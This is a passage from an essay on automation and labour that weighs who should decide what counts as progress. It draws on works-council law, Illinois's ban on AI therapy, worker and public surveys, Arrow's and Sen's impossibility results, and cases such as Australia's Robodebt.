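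The council has much more power when software can monitor people. An employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology designed to track employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts have read this to cover almost any system that can do so. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer had no way to monitor what they did there.

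In a call centre, these rules would have the odd effect of giving workers a stronger say over a tool that helps them than over one that replaces them. Virgin Media O2's Lumi tool listens to advisers' conversations, so in Germany it would almost certainly need the council's consent. A voice agent that answers calls without an adviser records much less about the staff, so the council would have less power over it.

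When a company with more than 20 employees plans large job cuts or fundamentally new working methods, it must normally negotiate with the council. The council can't veto the plan, but it can usually force the company to compensate affected workers through a "social plan", for example with severance pay or retraining. Social plans therefore provide some of the compensation that the Kaldor–Hicks test only requires to be possible. The employer and its customers bear the cost. Displaced workers in companies without a council get no such plan.

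### Therapy in Illinois

A legislature can also take the decision away from employers and workers. In August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* barred everyone except licensed professionals from offering psychotherapy to the public, including through AI on the internet. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, handle bills and keep notes, but needs the client's written consent to record a session for this purpose. AI may not talk to clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

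The Act exempts religious counselling, support from people who have had similar problems, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. So a priest without clinical training may still comfort a depressed parishioner, though a company may not sell that parishioner a chatbot as a therapist.

The law's stated purpose is to protect patients from unqualified providers. This is a concern for their health, which the capability view counts as a functioning. IDFPR's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), adds that the law protects the jobs of thousands of providers. AEI objects that this mixes a real safety concern with economic protection. Both reasons support the law as long as chatbots are bad therapists, but a good chatbot would meet the safety concern and still threaten the jobs.

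There is some evidence that a carefully built chatbot can help. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a trial of one called Therabot. Users' symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, far more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show what an unsupervised commercial app would do.

The law is most likely to hurt people who can't find or afford a therapist. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* points to a shortage of therapists and a growing number of people who turn to AI instead. Ash, an app marketed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois and told them, according to Newsday, that the law leaves unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". Ash has an interest in saying so, but the claim has some merit, because a general chatbot that never claims to offer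 therapy may fall outside the Act.

Nevada passed a similar law in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont passed restrictions in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Tennessee's law is narrower and stops companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Rhode Island's takes effect in January 2027. Utah allows therapy chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them (Quartz, 2026). Patients in Utah can therefore choose a chatbot over a human therapist, which Illinois does not allow.

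### What workers want machines to do

Most workers have no contract, council or law of this kind, so surveys are the main evidence of what they would choose. The best known is WORKBank, which Stanford University researchers built in early 2025 and described in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks they knew from their jobs. Workers first talked about their work and considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task completely.

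The average answer was above 3, the middle of the scale, for 46.1 percent of the tasks. Only about 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6 percent averaged 2 or less. Among people who gave at least a 3, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed or thought their jobs depended on. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks got a positive rating, and several people said they would let AI handle administration but not creative work.

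Workers also said how much human involvement each task needs, on what Shao and colleagues call the Human Agency Scale.

| Level | Role of the person | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None, because AI does the task alone | Automation |
| H2 | A little input helps AI work at its best | Automation |
| H3 | Equal partner, and the pair does better than either alone | Augmentation |
| H4 | AI needs the person's input to finish the task | Augmentation |
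| H5 | AI can't function without the person's continuous involvement | Augmentation |

Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners to rate the same tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

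The expert ratings are out of date because they describe AI systems from early 2025, and scores on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark have risen steeply since. The experts thought only mathematicians and aerospace engineers mostly needed H5, a judgement that looks especially dated for mathematicians.

Shao and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings to sort tasks into four zones. Tasks that workers want to hand over are in the "green light" zone if AI can already do them, and in the "R&D opportunity" zone if it can't. Tasks that workers want to keep are in the "red light" zone if AI can do them, and in the "low priority" zone if it can't. As AI improves, tasks move from the low priority zone to the red light zone. Work that seemed safe in early 2025 because AI did it badly is therefore likely to be disputed next.

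Shao and colleagues also compared these zones with the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investor. About 41 percent of company-task matches fell in the two zones where workers didn't want automation. They call this a critical mismatch, but the average number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between zones. Start-ups seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than worked against them. Research papers on AI agents fit workers' wishes better, concentrating more on tasks that workers wanted to hand over but AI couldn't yet do.

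Newer surveys suggest that AI may not relieve people of the tasks they most dislike. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit and colleagues compared workers with AI developers and found that the tasks workers associate with happiness or a sense of control may be disproportionately exposed to AI. Developers said they emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination in their systems, while workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical.

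*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) examined 754 American occupations and found that those more exposed to AI tend to be less dull, dirty and dangerous. This is partly because these jobs also differ in pay, schooling and physical demands. When Yu adjusted for those differences, the link remained clear on one measure of exposure but became uncertain on the other. A robot that sorts car parts might relieve more drudgery than a chatbot that drafts letters, even though robots caused the strike at Hyundai.

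### What the public would allow

We can learn little from workers' wishes about which jobs other people want to keep human. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked American adults about other people's jobs as well as their own. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each of the 2,357 participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people.

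The public supported automating 30 percent of occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58 percent with better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and should fade as AI improves. But 12 percent of occupations stayed off limits because people thought automating them would be morally wrong. The public did not support automating the remaining 30 percent or so even with better and cheaper AI, but did not object on principle.

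The off-limits group includes caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. On a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance at automation, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64 and administrative law judges 5.62. Athletes, at 5.52, are a different case because a race is meant to test people, even if a machine could run faster. File clerks scored 2.17 and switchboard operators 2.52, so the public probably won't defend call-centre advisers' jobs on principle.

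These results fit the Illinois law, but the state's reason for it was different from the respondents' objection. The state said it was protecting patients from unqualified software, which is a concern about performance. Many of Friis and Riley's respondents would object to an AI therapist even if it were excellent. A legislature that shared their view would have no reason to lift the ban when the software improved.

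The public's moral objections to automation also don't protect the people with the most to lose. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people object to automating tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of white and female workers. Laws based on these attitudes could narrow the gap between men and women but widen the gaps between rich and poor and between racial groups.

### How far to trust the answers

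Shao and colleagues asked whether workers wanted AI to do a task "for you". That wording suggests the worker keeps the job and gains some time. A worker who would like software to write her weekly report might answer differently if her employer planned to dismiss her as a result. The prompts about job loss help, but a worker can't know in advance what her employer will do. The 46.1 percent is therefore good evidence that people want relief from some tasks, but not that they would accept being replaced.

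Self-interest affects both kinds of survey. A worker may call a task essentially human because her salary depends on it, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have hidden their real views because they feared for their jobs. Members of the public have the opposite bias. Friis and Riley's survey covered 940 occupations, so most people were judging jobs that weren't theirs, and a teacher loses nothing by approving the automation of file clerks.

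Workers seem to understand the risk to themselves. *What is Work For?* (2026), based on a survey of about 6,500 workers in four countries, found that people felt most threatened in the occupations where other evidence suggests automation might occur. So workers who want to keep their tasks are probably not just misinformed about what machines can do.

What people want can also change once they have used the technology. Noy and Zhang (2023) randomly gave some professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks. Those who got it enjoyed the work more, and became both more excited and more worried about automation. A survey taken before a tool arrives can't show which feeling will last. Researchers would need to ask the same workers again a year later, and to use larger samples. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks, at most ten each. That gives fewer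 than 12 ratings per task on average, so one unusual respondent could noticeably change a task's score.

None of these surveys asked customers what they would give up to keep a person in a job. Shao and colleagues asked only the people who do each task, so they learned that editors want to stay essential but not whether readers would pay for human editors. Friis and Riley asked the public, but people can say that AI should never do a job without having to pay or wait for a human. Illinois could learn more by offering people on therapists' waiting lists a choice between a supervised chatbot now and a human therapist in three months. Some would refuse the chatbot, but others might accept it even if they would have called it repugnant before they needed help.

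## Whose definition should govern

If editors want to keep editing and readers would rather have cheaper news, a survey can't determine whose wish should come first. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and who that is largely determines which definition of progress is used. Managers usually judge a machine by its effect on costs, unions by its effect on jobs and working conditions, and politicians by whatever their voters care about.

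### Buyers and firms

A strong argument for letting the market decide what counts as progress comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek pointed out that nobody has all the knowledge needed to run an economy. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

Nobody knows, either, which callers would welcome a voice agent at midnight and which would hang up. A company that guesses wrong loses customers to a rival that guessed better, and an adviser who hates the new system can look for another employer. People don't have to agree about progress, because each buyer applies their own standard. Hayek also thought that people's aims change as they learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him: "Human reason can neither predict nor deliberately shape its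 own future." If he was right, a government that fixed a definition today might get in the way of a better one.

But buyers with more money have more votes. Suppose a company charges callers £2 to speak to a human adviser, which is what the call costs it. A well-off caller who slightly prefers talking to a person pays it. A pensioner who can't follow the voice agent needs the line more but can afford only £1, so she goes without. Taxpayers have no vote at all, though they support the advisers who lose their jobs and can't find other work.

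Defenders of the market can reply that giving the pensioner money is better than regulating phone lines, since she may prefer to spend it on heating. Governments can also tax firms for the costs they impose on others. These are good replies, but a legislature would have to decide how much money to transfer and which costs to tax, so buyers and firms can't settle everything between them.

Firms may also choose badly by their own countries' standards. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reframing AI* (2023), Acemoglu blames the taxes that favour software, an excessive focus on cutting costs, and labour movements too weak to push back. Blaming weak labour movements implies that workers should have some power of their own.

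### The people who do the work

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers govern their staff. Most American employers can tell workers what to wear and when they may talk, and can dismiss them for almost any reason. She calls this government private because the people who live under it have no say in it. If people who must obey a state's laws are entitled to a share in making them, then an adviser should have a share in deciding whether software listens to her calls.

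Critics answer that the adviser can resign. Anderson replies that Italians' freedom to emigrate did not stop Mussolini from being a dictator. The comparison is exaggerated, because changing employers is much easier than changing countries. But resigning does little to help an adviser when every call centre has automated the same task, because she has nowhere else to use her skill.

A harder objection is that workers could block gains to many other people. In the earlier example, software replaced 100 advisers, who lost $1.96 million in the first year, while customers and owners gained $3.0 million. If the advisers voted based only on their own incomes, they would reject the software.

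A veto need not be final, though. The company could offer the advisers $2.2 million for their consent. They would be better off financially, and $0.8 million would remain for customers and owners. The advisers would then actually receive compensation that might otherwise have been only possible.

This kind of bargain fails when the people who gain are not part of it. If software finds cancers earlier, patients live longer, but a hospital that receives a fixed fee for each scan can't use those extra years of life to compensate its staff. Workers with a veto could also hold out for nearly the whole $3.0 million, leaving customers with almost nothing. So the case for compensating workers and giving them a say in how a machine changes their work is stronger than the case for letting them veto its use altogether.

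The reason workers deserve a say also affects who else does. If they deserve one because the decision affects them, customers deserve one too. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has pointed out that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. Anderson's narrower reason, that workers have to take orders from the company, doesn't apply to customers.

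### Voters and experts

A legislature can represent people whom firms and unions leave out, because each adult has one vote, whatever their income. A law can also bind every competitor at once, so a company that wants to keep its human phone line doesn't lose business to one that closes it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) because it gives equal weight to each person's judgement when people sincerely disagree. His argument suits a dispute about the meaning of progress, since the procedure can be fair even if the majority is wrong.

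Majorities can also impose one ideal of life on everybody. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted that the law might stop most industry for one day a week, because a worker can't easily keep a day off unless other workers do the same. But he rejected laws against Sunday amusements, because people who disapproved of them could stay at home.

Mill's distinction works well for automation. Requiring care homes to offer residents some human company protects an option that one resident could not secure alone. A ban on using software to write a wedding speech would only enforce other people's taste. Illinois's ban on AI therapy falls between these cases, because it protects some patients from bad treatment and denies others a treatment they would choose.

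Elected politicians also tend to think only as far ahead as the next election. This is one reason the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath would shift some power to technocrats and to slower forms of politics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Experts can also apply one standard consistently. For example, HM Treasury sets a price for a point of life satisfaction so that government departments don't each invent their own.

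An economist can know how much unemployment lowers life satisfaction without knowing how much life satisfaction matters. Experts who also decide how much it matters are being paternalistic, however good their data. The philosopher David Estlund argues that such experts may well be right, but that being right doesn't give them authority over others.

Governments can avoid some of this by letting experts advise and politicians decide. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends limits on greenhouse gas emissions more than a decade ahead, and Parliament votes on them. A similar committee could forecast how many displaced advisers would find work and at what pay, and Parliament would decide how much their losses should count. The two jobs are not always easy to separate. In the call-centre example, the effect of income on life satisfaction looked like a technical matter, but the verdict depended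 on it.

### People without a vote

Buyers, workers and voters cannot speak for people who are not yet born. Everyone alive today could agree to let a skill die out, or to let a few families own the machines, and leave the consequences to their descendants. Markets give distant losses very little weight. At an interest rate of 3 percent, an investor treats a loss of £1 million a century from now as equal to a loss of about £52,000 today.

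Nobody knows what future people will want. The American economist Robert Solow argued in 1991 that the present generation therefore owes them a general capacity to live well rather than any particular thing. This counts in favour of automation, since machines and knowledge are a large part of what one generation leaves to the next. It also counts against decisions that are hard to undo. A later generation can speed up automation that has gone too slowly, but it may be unable to go back if people have lost control of the machines or forgotten how to do the work.

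A few governments have tried to give future people a representative. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies plan for the long term but can't overrule them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they lived there in 2060, and they favoured harder, longer-term projects than residents who spoke for the present. Both methods rely on living people's guesses about what future people would want, but they are better than giving future people no representation.

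People in other countries have no vote either. A garment worker in Bangladesh can lose her job because of a machine that American voters subsidised. Unlike future people, she can say what she wants, and her government can negotiate for her.

### Why no formula can choose

Every candidate has faults, but combining everyone's views with a formula is also difficult. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) warned that a committee trying to reflect all its members' wishes when designing a horse might end up with a centaur. The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose three councillors must decide who answers a town's helpline.

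| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advisers alone | Advisers with an AI tool | Software alone | Trusts people more than machines |
| 2 | Advisers with an AI tool | Software alone | Advisers alone | Thinks the present service is too slow |
| 3 | Software alone | Advisers alone | Advisers with an AI tool | Wants low costs, and the tool costs extra |

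Two of the three prefer advisers alone to advisers with a tool, and two prefer advisers with a tool to software alone. But two also prefer software alone to advisers alone, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785.

The chair can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. If the council first votes on whether to give advisers the tool, advisers alone win and then lose to software. If it first chooses between advisers with the tool and software, advisers with the tool win and then lose to advisers alone.

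In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other method of combining rankings is free of such faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that look reasonable. The method must work whatever rankings people have. It must produce a ranking and never a circle. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. No single person's preferences may always prevail. The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No method can meet all five when there are three or more options.

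Voting is still useful despite the theorem, but anyone who designs a voting method has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Majority voting works if people's views fit on a line from least to most automation and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. Councillor 3 doesn't fit this pattern, because they prefer both extremes to the middle. Giving points for each place in a ranking breaks the last condition, and here it produces a three-way tie. As the Institute for New Economic Thinking notes, giving up that condition can also favour options with broad but mild support over ones that a majority strongly prefers.

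Another way out is to count how strongly people feel. Arrow rejected this because he thought there was no meaningful way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. WELLBYs do compare them, by counting a point of life satisfaction equally for everyone. This may be a good assumption, but it is still a judgement about fairness.

The same proof applies to any set of rankings, not only people's. If each of the four definitions of progress gave a ranking of three plans for a call centre, choosing between the plans by majority could produce the same cycle.

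According to The New York Review of Books, Nozick held that there are only individuals and their choices, and the economist James Buchanan attacked the idea of combining preferences into a "social choice". On this view, society needs rules of property and contract but no ranking of its own. But somebody still has to choose those rules, including whether an adviser or her employer owns the recordings of her calls, which affects how cheaply software can replace her.

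### Who cleans the flat?

Even unanimous agreement can be a bad guide. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with giving each person control over a small part of their own life. Sen's example involved two people and a scandalous novel, but it works just as well with a household task.

Ruth and Tom live in neighbouring flats, and a cleaning robot is available for one of them this week. Ruth thinks people should clean up after themselves, so her first choice is for nobody to use it. Her second is to use it herself, because she doesn't want Tom to get lazier. Tom thinks housework is a waste of life, so his first choice is for Ruth to use the robot, his second is to use it himself, and his last is for nobody to use it.

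Now suppose each of them can decide about their own flat. Ruth would rather nobody used the robot than have it in her flat, so "nobody" beats "Ruth". Tom would rather use it than leave it idle, so "Tom" beats "nobody". But both would rather Ruth had it than Tom, so "Ruth" beats "Tom" and the ranking is circular again. Sending the robot to Ruth overrides her right to refuse it, and leaving it idle overrides Tom's right to use it. If Tom gets it, both would have preferred that Ruth had it.

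Ruth and Tom could make a deal in which she accepts the robot and he goes without. Sen doubted that this solved the problem, because somebody would have to check that Tom was doing his own scrubbing and that Ruth wasn't sending the robot away. Nozick answered that rights determine who may decide what, rather than ranking outcomes. People then choose within those limits, so Tom gets the robot and there is nothing left for society to decide.

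Philosophers and economists have not settled the matter. Pressler (1987), in *Rights and Social Choice*, noted many proposed solutions but no general consensus. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can persist even when people may describe the same events differently. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, found a version of the conflict in Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which says that people are free when they are not at somebody else's mercy. Anderson wants something similar for workers, so her view may face the same difficulty.

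The most useful lesson for automation is that some preferences deserve less weight than others. Ruth's wishes about her own flat should count for more than her wishes about Tom's. Surveys that ask people whether software should do somebody else's job collect many preferences like Ruth's about Tom's flat.

### Comparing people by their own priorities

The French economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed a measure that gives each person's own priorities a larger role. It is called equivalent income. First, researchers choose a reference situation, such as good health. Then they ask what income, in that situation, would be exactly as good for the person as the life they have now. In symbols, if person $i$ has income $y_i$ and other circumstances $q_i$, and the reference circumstances are $q^*$, the equivalent income $y_i^*$ satisfies

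$$(y_i^*,\,q^*)\sim_i(y_i,\,q_i)$$

where $\sim_i$ means that person $i$ finds the two equally good.

Suppose Ana loved her job as an adviser, lost it to software and now receives $30,000 a year from the state. She says she would be just as well off with her job and $18,000. Cara works as a file clerk for $22,000. She cares less than Ana about having a job, and would be just as content with no job and $26,000.

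| | Present situation | Equivalent income if the reference is having a job | Equivalent income if the reference is having no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No job, $30,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Cara | Job, $22,000 | $22,000 | $26,000 |

Ana is better off by ordinary income but worse off when having a job is the reference, because she has lost something worth $12,000 a year to her. Jones and Klenow's formula can't capture this because it uses a single set of preferences. A survey of life satisfaction might miss it too if Ana is cheerful by temperament. Sen's cheerful man who cannot walk would have a low equivalent income if he would give up a lot of money to be able to walk, so equivalent income would reflect his need for a wheelchair.

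Arrow's theorem also doesn't rule out the measure, because the measure violates the last of his conditions. It compares two situations using people's views of a third, the reference.

Its greatest weakness shows in the table's last column, where the reference is having no job and Ana comes out ahead again, though nothing about either woman has changed. For health, Fleurbaey has a good reason to use good health as the reference, because among healthy people the richer person seems better off however much each would pay to avoid illness. Work has no equally obvious reference. A trade unionist would probably choose the first reference and the founders of Mechanize might well choose the second, so the old dispute would return as a dispute over which reference to use.

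People may also find such trade-offs hard to judge. Jayamma at the brick kiln, for example, would probably have given up nothing for a job she had never imagined having. Once researchers have everyone's equivalent income, they must still decide how much extra weight to give the poorest.

### Progress without a fixed goal

Philip Kitcher thinks of progress as "progress from" rather than "progress to", so people can make progress by solving existing problems without agreeing on a final goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a situation as a possible moral problem when some person or group resents it. In his view, a solution is justified if everyone affected would accept it after discussing it with full information and sympathy for one another.

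At a call centre, the problem might be that callers wait forty minutes, or that advisers now get only angry callers. Managers, advisers and callers could look for a change that eases both complaints without first agreeing on the value of a WELLBY. For example, software could take half the easy calls and leave the other half to give advisers some relief.

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi takes a similar view in *Critique of Forms of Life* (2018), where she treats ways of living as attempts to solve problems and judges them by whether people can learn from what goes wrong. By this standard, a company would take a step backwards by using software that soothes unhappy customers so well that no manager ever hears their complaints, even if costs fell and satisfaction scores rose.

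This approach avoids false precision, but it still needs a standard whenever solving one person's problem makes another's worse. If callers want no wait and the company can only afford that by dismissing advisers, somebody has to decide which problem is more serious. Kitcher would leave that to the ideal conversation, which nobody can hold. Anderson doubts that discussion is enough, because people with unaccountable power often can't see the wrongs they do. She puts more trust in protest, and her main evidence is the history of abolition. On her account, the strikes at Hyundai and the American ports might be a way to find out what the problem is as well as to get better terms.

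Amy Allen, an American critical theorist, asks who has taken part in defining progress so far. In *The End of Progress* (2016), she argues that European thinkers defined progress so that Europe came out ahead, and that this helped to justify colonial rule. Other critics add that Europe's advance depended partly on forced labour and on silver from the Americas, which flattering accounts leave out. Allen still thinks people should try to improve the world, but she wants them to begin by "unlearning", or questioning the point of view they have inherited.

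Allen's argument has some force here. The occupations in OpenAI's GDPval come from American statistics, and the best-known survey of which tasks workers would hand over to machines polled Americans. Critics can fairly reply that unlearning is no guide to which machines to build, and that people need some standard to call the abolition of slavery an improvement. Her advice is most useful earlier, when someone is deciding whom to ask.

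### Dignity instead of preference

Pope Leo XIV rejects the assumption that the answer depends on what people want. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, and it starts from human dignity. On this view, people's worth doesn't depend on their productivity or on anyone's preferences, including their own.

The Pope has said that he took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with workers during the industrial revolution. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), a later encyclical in the same tradition, John Paul II held that, because of human dignity, work gets its value mainly from the person who does it rather than from what it produces. He called technology the worker's ally when it makes work easier, but wrote that it can become almost an enemy when it takes away people's satisfaction, responsibility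 or employment.

John Paul II's view implies that the replaced adviser has lost a way of developing as a person as well as an income. A defender of output could say that she has lost only the income, which money can replace. Even on John Paul II's view, she need not keep that particular job, since she could develop through other work or through caring for her family.

The usual objection is that dignity is too vague to settle anything. One person may think it undignified for a machine to wash an old man, while the old man thinks it undignified for a stranger to do it. Overriding his choice in the name of his own dignity would also be paternalistic. A second objection is that people who don't share the Pope's faith have no reason to accept his premises. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a partial answer, because governments with very different beliefs agreed on a list of rights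 based on dignity without agreeing on where dignity comes from. Dignity works better for ruling out a few ways of treating people than for ranking ordinary decisions.

### Private tasks

No candidate has the best claim to every decision, so it makes sense to divide the decisions by type of task. Private tasks are the ones people do for themselves or their households, such as cooking, cleaning, or writing to a friend.

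The German philosopher Robert Spaemann distinguished two kinds of progress, which The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* (2024) explains with his own examples. Building a house is progress only because it leads to a finished house. Practising a Beethoven sonata can be progress even if the pianist never masters it, because playing is worth doing in itself. A robot that finishes the house sooner is an obvious gain, but software that plays the sonata perfectly does nothing for the pianist.

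Cooking dinner is a chore for a tired parent and a pleasure for a keen cook, and an official can't tell which from outside. The individual should therefore decide, and the consumption definition has the best claim to govern, as long as it includes free time and what things are worth to their users. Most of the good and bad effects fall on the person who chooses, so the usual objections about harm to outsiders and unequal power carry less weight.

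Evidence that private choices were trapping people would overturn this. If most users of an AI companion said they would pay to live in a world where nobody used one, the value they put on their own subscriptions would be misleading, as with the teenager on Facebook. Children are another exception. A twelve-year-old who lets software write all her essays is giving up abilities before she can know whether she wants them, so parents and schools have good reason to judge by capability.

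### Workplace tasks

Employers choose the technology used at work, but it also affects advisers and customers. Employers should be able to propose and test new technology, since they know the costs. Staff should share in decisions about how it changes their work, and the law should guarantee compensation and a minimum standard of treatment.

The subjective wellbeing definition narrowly has the best claim here. It can measure a customer's lower bill, an adviser's lost wage and the harm of unemployment on one scale, which output can't do. The main objection, that people get used to bad conditions, is also weaker than usual, because people rarely get used to unemployment or disagreeable work. Some do, as Jayamma did, so capability should set the minimum.

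Better estimates could overturn this conclusion. If researchers can't agree on how much income raises life satisfaction, totals in WELLBYs will keep reversing for reasons unrelated to the workplace, and it would be more honest to use a simpler measure such as weighted consumption. If displaced people in a well-funded system soon became as satisfied as the German pensioners, there would be less reason to slow automation for their sake. If nearly all of them quickly found equally good jobs, the definitions would mostly agree and output would be an adequate measure.

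### Tasks that exercise public authority

Judges, police officers, tax inspectors and benefits officials make decisions that people must obey. People cannot choose a different tax office, so the market argument fails. A legislature should decide which of these tasks software may do, within limits that courts enforce.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can go wrong. From about 2015 to 2019, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared their benefits with their yearly income, spread evenly over the year. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. The software would treat her as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported earning nothing. She would then receive a demand for repayment and have to find old payslips to prove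 it wrong. The scheme was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay more than A$700 million.

Robodebt raised far more debts with far fewer staff, so by a crude measure of productivity it looked like a success while it lasted. But its victims lost a capability, because they could no longer get an explanation from someone who understood their case and could put it right. The capability definition has the best claim to govern this group of tasks, since taking part in public life on equal terms includes being able to challenge a decision and have somebody answer for it.

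A slow or biased human service could overturn a presumption in favour of officials, though. If a claimant waits a year for a caseworker, she may have fewer real options than if software approved her claim in a day and a person heard any appeal within a week. On the capability view, the software system could be better even though a machine does more of the work. Researchers could compare the two systems by measuring how quickly claimants get paid, how often appeals succeed, and whether people who have difficulty with forms or phones manage to appeal.

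Some jobs include tasks that call for different decision-makers. On a benefits helpline, staff should have a say in the use of a tool that listens to advisers' calls, because that is a workplace matter. Refusing a claim, however, is an exercise of public authority, so neither staff nor managers should be able to hand it to software without the legislature's permission.
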